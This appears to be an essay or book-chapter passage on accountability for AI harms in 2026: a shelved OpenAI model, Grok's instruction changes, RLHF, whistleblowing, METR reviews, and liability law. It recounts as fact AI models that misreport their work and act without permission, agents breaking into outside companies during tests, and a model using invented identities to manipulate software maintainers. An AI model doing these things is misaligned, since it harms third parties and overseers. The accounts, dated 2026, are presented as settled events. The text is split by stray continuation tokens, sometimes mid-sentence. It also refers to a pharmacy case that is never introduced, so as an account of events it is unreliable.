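On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less consistently honest about what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

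Jain told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report (Beaumont, 2026), calls the decision a delay, while Zeff says OpenAI scrapped the release. The two accounts differ mostly in wording, since OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same underlying model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. GPT-6.1 was an easier case for the safety team than GPT-4o because it scored poorly on formal alignment tests, which measure how closely a model does what people want. The GPT-4o testers had only an impression of the model to weigh against good numbers.

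OpenAI had also had problems that summer, including tests in which its models harmed outside organisations. It had paused some training for two weeks, raised its alignment thresholds and introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any large training run of this kind. This would give safety teams a say months earlier, before a company has a finished product that it wants to sell.

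In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with the decision but objects to OpenAI being the one to make it. Users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had to give up a launch just before its developer conference. Jackson argues that companies gain financially from having the leading model, and that competitors may be less careful even if OpenAI continues to act sensibly. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

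Some commercial pressure also weighed against a launch. Jackson mentions that investors were reacting badly to news about unsafe models, and OpenAI's president was due at the White House the next day for a meeting about AI. This scrutiny gave the company good business reasons to be careful, so the case is weak evidence of what it would do under less scrutiny.

The public also knows less about this decision than about the GPT-4o one. OpenAI explained which faults it had found, but did not disclose what its advisory group recommended or who made the final decision. People rarely ask about this when a decision turns out well, but if the next one is worse, they will want to know whether Jain can refuse a launch herself or only advise against it.

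### Grok, and the employee who changed the instructions

OpenAI as a company accepted responsibility for GPT-4o. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave narrower explanations for three failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025.

In February, users found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the instructions without authorisation and bypassed its review process. In July, Grok praised Hitler. xAI apologised and traced the problem to an update to the code that fed instructions to the bot. It said the update was independent of the language model.

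All three explanations may be accurate. An employee who secretly changes a product deserves blame, but someone else decided how easily one person could rewrite the instructions of a chatbot with millions of users. Thompson judges executives by whether they can say they had not expected a mistake, and after February xAI could no longer say that about this kind of mistake. After the May incident, it promised to require reviews of such changes, monitor Grok around the clock and publish its instructions, all of which it could have done three months earlier.

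xAI's July explanation helps an engineer find the fault but does little to change who is responsible. xAI wrote the model and the code around it, and owned X, the social network where Grok posted. In the faulty update, a person had written English instructions for the bot to match the tone of other people's posts and not to fear offending the politically correct. For someone reading the posts, it makes no difference which part of xAI's software contained those instructions.

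### A test of GPT-4 without the safety board

Rules requiring approval before a release do little if a company can go ahead without it. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a "Reckless" Race for Dominance* (2024) that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval.

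A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company confirmed that some of the tests had included results from an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed them.

Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, adds that an OpenAI board member learned of the test from an employee in a hallway. The board member had just spent hours in a board meeting with Altman, who had not mentioned it.

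Microsoft had the most direct power over the test, so it bears most of the responsibility for it. OpenAI's leaders are responsible for what they did once they knew, including what they told their directors. The directors had the authority to ask questions but didn't know the one fact that would have prompted them to. This is a concern for anyone relying on OpenAI's current rules, because its board still depends largely on briefings from the people it oversees.

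### Did safety research make risky products sellable?

This section has so far described safety researchers mostly as advisers whose advice managers sometimes followed. Some critics think these researchers are also responsible for their own inventions, especially reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential version of the method in 2017, when Christiano worked at OpenAI. People compare pairs of outputs, and a second model learns to score outputs so that the scores predict which one people will prefer. If outputs A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). If A scores one point higher than B, that chance is about 73%. The developer then trains the main model to produce high-scoring outputs.

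Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turned language models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger but lacked this training. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT a few months later. Critics argue that researchers who wanted to make AI safer gave companies what they needed to sell it, and that the resulting money and competition left less time to solve the harder safety problems.

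Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that he had worked on RLHF because he thought researchers needed to get a simple technique working before they could make progress on harder problems, such as supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge. He also thought its commercial effect was small, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well and companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway. He argued that holding it back might even have been dangerous, since people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden jump when somebody found out what the models could do.

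Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, disagreed in the comments. He gave much more weight than the essay did to RLHF's part in ChatGPT's success, and to the investment and corporate rivalry that ChatGPT set off.

The results of Ouyang and colleagues partly support both sides. People preferred the largest RLHF model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with some good examples. If the two had been equally good, the figure would have been 50%, so prompting, an easier alternative to RLHF, closed some of the gap but left much of it. We can't infer from this experiment how successful a chatbot without RLHF would have been, which is what Christiano and Habryka disagree about.

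Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF is relevant, and probably right, as an estimate of how much difference his work made. It fails as an excuse because, as Thompson argued, everyone who might have invented the method could say the same. Christiano mostly uses it as an estimate. He doesn't deny having contributed, and argues that the work was worth doing.

The GPT-4o update is a useful test of how far an inventor's responsibility extends. Researchers had known for years that a method that rewards what people prefer will sometimes reward flattery. They had a duty to warn others, and several published warnings. But Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021 and had no say in whether to add the thumbs-up signal or launch the update, so he bears far less responsibility for the flattery than the people who made those choices.

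### Staying, resigning and speaking out

A safety researcher who thinks their company is being reckless can stay and argue, leave, or tell people outside it, and researchers at OpenAI have done all three.

Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned a month earlier because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he believed refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

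Resigning ends a person's contribution to the company's future work, but it doesn't undo their earlier work, and it removes someone who might have objected to the next launch. Resigning with a public explanation does more, because the board, regulators and other employees can act on the explanation. For someone who knows about a specific danger, leaving quietly looks more like avoiding responsibility than meeting it.

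People who stay at a company often say that their replacement would care less about safety. This is a good reason if they can point to a decision that they changed. The researchers whose concerns stopped GPT-6.1 Astra could point to one. The GPT-4o testers could not at the time, although their warning later helped to change the rules. Someone who has objected for years without affecting anything may be doing more for the company's reputation than for its users. Even then, the duty to object does not require them to succeed. Resigning is also harder for a junior tester with a family to support than for a famous scientist whom competitors want to hire.

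In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protected them too little because these laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

### Whistleblower protection in 2026

California's frontier AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, partly fills this gap. A developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and regularly inform their directors about the reports.

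The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking. It applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues, but not to a newspaper. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who had reported GPT-4o's flattery to the authorities would probably not have qualified for protection.

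In the EU, the general Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects more people than the Californian law, including contractors, former employees and job applicants. It also protects people who go to the press if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. However, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that the company is breaking the law, whereas in California a serious enough danger qualifies.

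Companies also have their own reporting channels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets any employee report a suspected breach of the policy and request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, except where these are highly sensitive. The right to request this information is valuable because employees can see whether the leadership followed the advice. But reporting a breach to the company doesn't help much if the chief executive committed it.

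### What METR could check at Anthropic

A company that doesn't want to rely on brave employees can let outsiders examine its reasoning. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did this for Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. (The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which hardly counts as an outside opinion.)

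Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought it was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

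Anthropic allowed these serious criticisms to be published, although it had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. But the reviewers worked entirely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its argument followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete. Some examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, so people who read only what a company publishes may be too optimistic.

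METR had much better access, under different conditions, for its next project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a fair reason, since publishing this information could make AI more dangerous, but withholding it also benefits Anthropic commercially. METR could at least disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it.

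The public can therefore check only part of METR's reasoning and has to trust its judgment for the rest. This is still better than trusting Anthropic alone, because METR was willing to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date, and had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

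## Who answered when safety tests harmed outside companies in 2026

METR's reviewers worked from documents, but many safety tests let a model take actions. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models in cybersecurity tests had reached real computer systems. Some had broken into companies unconnected to the tests.

These incidents suggest that harm, and therefore responsibility, can begin before deployment. The tests involved no product or customers. The models were also more dangerous than released ones in one way, because testers had told them to attack simulated targets and had turned off some safeguards to see what they could do. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks.

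Officials have struggled to describe this kind of harm. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes an experimental OpenAI model as "released", although the company was still testing it. MLex (2026) reported that some observers doubted whether consumer-protection law suited internal tests of non-commercial products.

| Test | Developer | Who controlled the environment | Outsiders affected | Discovery |
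|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face told OpenAI days later |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Anthropic | Irregular | Several organisations, in four incidents | Anthropic found them up to about seven months later |
| OpenAI's test with Irregular | OpenAI | Irregular | The owner of one website | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July; OpenAI gave no date for the test |
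| Meta's test with Irregular | Meta | Irregular | One company | Public by 7 August |
| AISI's test | OpenAI and Anthropic | AISI | Software maintainers and online services; AISI found no harm | AISI found it within three days |

### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI developed the models, ran the test and controlled the environment, so it had no supplier or customer to blame. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents in July that lasted about two and a half days. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. In a letter with other states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) complained that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated.

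OpenAI may also have had warnings. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises an earlier lawsuit, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet by 26 May. OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) describes a similar incident from earlier in the year, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it.

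In August, OpenAI (2026) wrote that security must improve as models become more capable. This is true, but it suggests that the breach happened because the models had outgrown reasonable precautions. If the dates in the lawsuit are right, OpenAI also had a specific warning and carried on. How much blame it deserves depends largely on what its staff understood on 5 July.

### Irregular and its three customers

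Irregular, a security-testing company with offices in Israel and the United States, builds simulated networks where developers test how well their models carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used Irregular.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records, and by 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident on 29 July. OpenAI therefore seems to have learned about this break-in because the Hugging Face breach led Anthropic to check its own records. The two victims that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the incidents.

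In the most serious of the three incidents, a model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Anthropic first reported that the model had reached several hundred rows of the company's data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another incident, harmful code from a model ran on 15 outside systems.

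Six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved in the incidents, or about 1 in 23,500. Such failures are rare, but a company that runs this many tests should expect some and plan for them. The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the evaluator Irregular says it usually checks that a fictional company's name doesn't match a real one, but missed this match because of "human oversight". It argues that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue and "are not materially separate incidents". It also says the problem was hard to detect because it affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

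Irregular declined to say whether there had been any incidents beyond those that the three developers announced, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He is right, and the difference matters most to the victims, because a company whose data a model has copied needs to know about its own break-in even if others had the same cause.

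Irregular also says it has no evidence that anyone breached a customer's systems. But its customers are the AI developers, and the companies the models attacked had never hired it.

### The UK government's test

AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave the models internet access to make its test more like a real attack. The test began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, so AISI could hardly claim the risk was unforeseen. But AISI was monitoring the test, and when it noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, it contained the activity within about an hour.

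AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, two by an OpenAI model and the other 17 by Anthropic's. ComplexDiscovery reports that in the worst episode, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used invented identities to try to influence people who maintain open-source software. The attempt failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI identified its own instructions as a possible cause, because it had told the models which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet.

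The Record contrasts AISI's report with Irregular's. AISI named the models, counted the incidents, said when it detected them and promised an independent review. It had knowingly taken the larger risk, but it gave outsiders much more information to judge it by. It was slower to tell the developers. OpenAI heard about the incident on 3 August, six days after AISI found it.

### "Misunderstanding", "misconfiguration" and "rogue"

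Anthropic attributed its incidents to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, a word that suggests each company had a reasonable but different idea of the arrangement. Neither has published what it believed or who was supposed to check. They could easily have cleared up the misunderstanding, because anyone can test whether a computer is connected to the internet.

OpenAI called its own incident at Irregular a "misconfiguration". The term points to the company that set up the environment without calling anyone careless. It also makes OpenAI seem uninvolved, although the test used an OpenAI model with reduced safeguards.

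Irregular used "human oversight" to mean a mistake, although in discussions of AI the phrase usually means people supervising a system. It applied the phrase only to the matching names. It wrote that internet access "was unintentionally made available", without saying who made it available.

Politicians and journalists have often called the models "rogue", which puts the blame on the software. California's lawyers reject this as science fiction and call the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Singhal worried that such language would stop people from examining human decisions, but here it seems to have led them to look more closely. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* says that Anthropic's models had not "escaped", which matters for blame because somebody had left the connection open.

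In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It later withdrew that view because the models had explained away considerable evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The revised explanation increases Anthropic's responsibility because Anthropic had trained the model, while Irregular controlled the environment.

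### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over the Hugging Face breach. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law by knowingly accessing another company's systems without permission, and that this was also unfair competition. It is asking the court to bar further unauthorised access and award legal fees, but not damages. OpenAI called the breach serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit".

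A California law in force since January prevents developers and users of AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This helps LASST, but it must still show that someone acted "knowingly". Some agents described their own conduct as unethical in their written reasoning, but a court may not treat that as OpenAI's knowledge. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST therefore also accuses employees or officers of actual knowledge or "willful blindness". The case could depend on what OpenAI's staff knew when they resumed the tests on 7 July.

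LASST must also show that it was itself injured. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the breach instead of doing other work. This seems a weak basis for a lawsuit, since LASST chose to give the briefings. Its founder said LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was doing nothing for what he called structural reasons. A company that works with AI developers may be reluctant to sue one.

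California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state wants an injunction and $2,500 for each proven violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, though it might count them differently. An injunction could matter far more to a company of OpenAI's size.

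The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. This accusation concerns accountability and is separate from whether OpenAI caused the harm. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Agent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026) notes that OpenAI points to stronger safeguards and its published reports. Both cases are at an early stage, so these are still allegations.

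### Proposals in Congress

*Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's September warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. The warning is accurate, but developers have a duty to prevent harm even if no court has decided who pays.

Senator Josh Hawley wants Congress to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to apply criminal penalties for hacking to both (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill by 1 October.

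A test of recklessness might fit the Hugging Face breach better than the incidents at Irregular, because continuing after a warning can be reckless, while a misunderstanding about a network connection may be only careless. Hawley's division between design and deployment has no obvious place for evaluators, who do neither in the usual sense. Graham's summary refers to "operators" of agents, which could include evaluators.

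Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws can be hard to apply because they require proof of intent. He recommended strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm without proof of fault. The CLAIM Act, a House proposal, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would help companies like the ones these models attacked, which had no contract with anyone involved.

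The day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". They may create a duty, but a company that breaks them faces no obvious penalty.

### Can a developer hand over a dangerous test?

Irregular controlled the environment and failed at a basic part of its job, so it deserves much of the blame. However, its customers still had a duty to supervise the tests, because they had made decisions that Irregular could not make. For example, only the developer can supply an unreleased model without its usual safeguards. Anthropic also told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but it had not made sure this was true.

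Anthropic could also have found the problem much sooner, because it needed only two days to find three incidents in records that went back to April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

Irregular says customers usually get their results within 48 to 72 hours. If the developers set these deadlines, they share responsibility for the checks Irregular had no time to make, by the reasoning Thompson applies to executives who reward employees for finishing quickly.

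The best objection to having developers supervise outside tests is that it could make the testers less independent. A developer that can stop a test at any time might stop one that is going badly for it. But it can check that the network is closed and that someone is monitoring the test without having any say in what the tester reports. It can also leave the monitoring to a capable tester, as long as it confirms that the monitoring is happening. This is probably the most a company can do with a government body like AISI, which decides how to run its own tests. The developer can still refuse to supply a model with reduced safeguards if the tester's answers are unsatisfactory.

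Anthropic has partly accepted this duty. In July it said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". In that statement it promised to repair the process, but did not accept all the blame or offer to pay.

By the end of August, Anthropic had asked everyone who tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices: isolating the test environment by default, checking the isolation before each evaluation, telling the model what it may and may not do, and monitoring it continuously. METR is investigating the incidents, with access to Anthropic's employees and records. OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards in outside tests, and how testers report incidents. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models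 it tests until it has a new process for containing them.

These changes are sensible, but a developer could use a tester's commitment the way it uses a customer's contract, to show that someone else was responsible for any failure. Anthropic also doesn't say in its published conditions who would compensate an outside company if a test went wrong again.

### Would liability discourage testing?

Anthropic found its incidents by searching for them, and a company that expects a lawsuit for every break-in it finds has a reason not to search. Evaluators are much smaller than their customers and might give up dangerous work, or make it less realistic, if one mistake could bankrupt them. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. If testers avoid realistic conditions, developers may release models without knowing how dangerous they are.

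It would be reasonable to make a company pay for leaving a connection open and unwatched, but a mistake to punish it because a test revealed a dangerous ability. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Such precautions need not end testing. Anthropic paused its external cyber tests and had restarted them under stricter conditions by 31 August. Skipping tests is also risky for a developer, because it could then release a model that does the same damage to many more people.

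The more serious danger is that developers will stop searching their test records for harm to outside companies, because those that search most carefully would attract the most lawsuits. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring them to search and report what they find, with lower penalties for those that tell victims promptly.

Strict liability is harder to defend because it makes even careful testers pay. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, told Semafor that a company could follow every best practice and still need new ones. But under a rule that requires fault, the company that the model attacked would bear the loss when a careful test goes wrong. The developer is a better choice, since it wants the test results in order to sell the model. Evaluators could remain liable only for their own carelessness, and developers could promise to cover their other losses, as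 some already do for business customers who face copyright claims.

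## How courts and statutes divide liability between developers and deployers

A developer's promise to cover an evaluator's losses doesn't extend to a stranger harmed by the test, so she needs a court to order somebody to pay. Courts start with whoever she has sued and the legal rule she relies on. Hilbert's layers of intention would instead suggest starting by dividing responsibility among everyone who contributed.

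### Four routes to compensation

To win a negligence claim, the customer in the pharmacy case would have to show that a defendant owed her a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Since the developer had measured 3 wrong answers in 100, she and the developer would mostly dispute whether it had been careful enough.

Under product liability law, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but often doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A dangerous design or a missing warning can count as a defect. Judges developed these rules for physical goods like cars and water heaters, so lawyers still argue about whether software is a product.

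Under the law of agency, a company is liable for what people and firms do on its behalf within the job it gave them. An AI model can't be an agent because it is not a legal person, but the company that supplies it can be. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that a human agent takes instructions from a client, while an AI system follows instructions from both its user and its developer.

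The component parts rule protects suppliers. A firm that makes bolts is not liable for a badly designed bridge unless the bolts were defective, or unless the firm was substantially involved in building them into the bridge and the combination was dangerous.

| Rule | Question about a dataset builder | Question about a developer | Question about a deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Should the group have foreseen that its unchecked data could injure a stranger? | Did it test, fix and warn as a careful developer would? | Was it careless to offer this system to these people? |
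| Product liability | Is a collection of text a product at all? | Was the model defective when the developer supplied it? | Did it sell the product under its own name, or alter it substantially? |
| Agency | Was the group acting for anyone else? | Did the deployer give it a decision to make on the deployer's behalf? | Was the supplier or employee doing the job the deployer had assigned? |
| Component parts | Was the data itself defective, or did the group help build it into the model? | Was the model itself defective, or did the developer help build it into the product? | Did it assemble the finished product, and so become the manufacturer? |

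Dataset builders face the least risk of liability under these rules. To hold the forum-data group liable for negligence, a court would have to find that researchers owe a duty to people they will never meet, even though at least two companies made their own decisions between the group's work and any harm. That seems unlikely unless the group hid a danger it knew about.

Lawyers disagree about whether AI needs new rules. A paper by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, concludes that English courts can extend their existing rules by analogy, according to A&O Shearman's summary, *AI liability*. *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) instead proposes different approaches for different kinds of AI harm.

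### When the party most at fault cannot pay

Suppose the bleeding leaves the customer permanently disabled, and a court values her loss at €1,000,000. It finds the software firm 60% at fault, the developer 30% and the pharmacy chain 10%. The software firm is insolvent and pays nothing.

| Party | Fault | Pays if each owes only its own share | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
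| Software firm (insolvent) | 60% | €0 | €0 |
| Developer | 30% | €300,000 | €750,000 |
| Pharmacy chain | 10% | €100,000 | €250,000 |
| Customer receives | | €400,000 | €1,000,000 |

If each party owes only its own share, the customer cannot recover the software firm's €600,000 share. Under joint and several liability, she can demand the full €1,000,000 from either of the other two. If the developer pays, it can recover a quarter of the money from the pharmacy, because the two split the loss in proportion to their fault, 30 to 10.

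Someone has to bear the cost of the insolvency, and two parties who were partly at fault seem fairer choices than a customer who was not. But the pharmacy, with 10% of the fault, then pays 25% of the loss, and it would pay all of it if the developer also became insolvent. Liability on this scale could ruin a university or small charity that made a minor mistake.

US states compromise in different ways. In California, defendants in cases like this are generally jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share for pain and suffering. Some states keep joint liability only for defendants with more than half the fault. Under that rule, this customer would recover €400,000, because the only party with more than half the fault has no money. Florida abolished joint liability for most negligence cases in 2006, which matters for the best-known lawsuit about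 a chatbot.

### The deployer: Moffatt v. Air Canada

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision was final and followed a hearing of the evidence, but it does not bind other courts.

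Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, recounts Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase comes from the tribunal's summary of Air Canada's defence, so the airline may not have put it so boldly. The tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

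No software supplier took part in the case. Moffatt didn't need to know who had built the chatbot or why it was wrong. This is a great advantage when a false statement costs a customer a few hundred dollars, because investigating the supply chain would cost far more than the claim.

### The vendor: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination, although Workday was not the employer for any of the jobs he had applied for. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applications, and that all of them turned him down. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

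US discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let Mobley's lawsuit proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim as a group. Neither order found that Workday had discriminated, and the company denies that it did.

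The theory would make a vendor directly liable to people it has no contract with. It also suggests a sensible limit, since a company that sells spreadsheets doesn't become an employer's agent when a manager uses one to list candidates but still makes the choice. A vendor whose software makes the choice is much more likely to be liable. The forum-data group would not be liable under this theory, because nobody had delegated a decision to it.

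### Developer and deployer in one: Google's AI Overviews

Google both trains the model behind its AI Overviews and shows the resulting summaries to the public above search results. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes how these summaries falsely linked two Munich publishing companies to scams and subscription schemes, apparently because the system had confused the companies with other businesses.

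The publishers won an interim injunction in a regional court in Munich on 28 May 2026, according to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. An interim injunction orders a party to stop doing something before a full trial. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

German courts had treated search engines more leniently because search engines mostly direct people to what others have written. The Munich judges gave three reasons for treating AI summaries differently: Google's system writes them in its own words, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. Google, which plans to appeal, replied that people can check the sources themselves and that the decision is not final, as reported in The Decoder's *Landmark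 German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

The third reason is particularly persuasive, because if a summary contains an accusation that no website made, the publishers have no website to sue. But the ruling doesn't settle how to divide liability between a developer and a deployer, because Google was both. Some of the reasoning could apply to a pharmacy that presents another company's model as its own assistant, but the argument about who generated the words could equally support holding the developer liable.

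### The defence of user misuse: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August, alleging that the chatbot gave him information about methods and helped him plan his death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". It says that OpenAI's monitoring flagged Adam mentioning suicide more than 200 times, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

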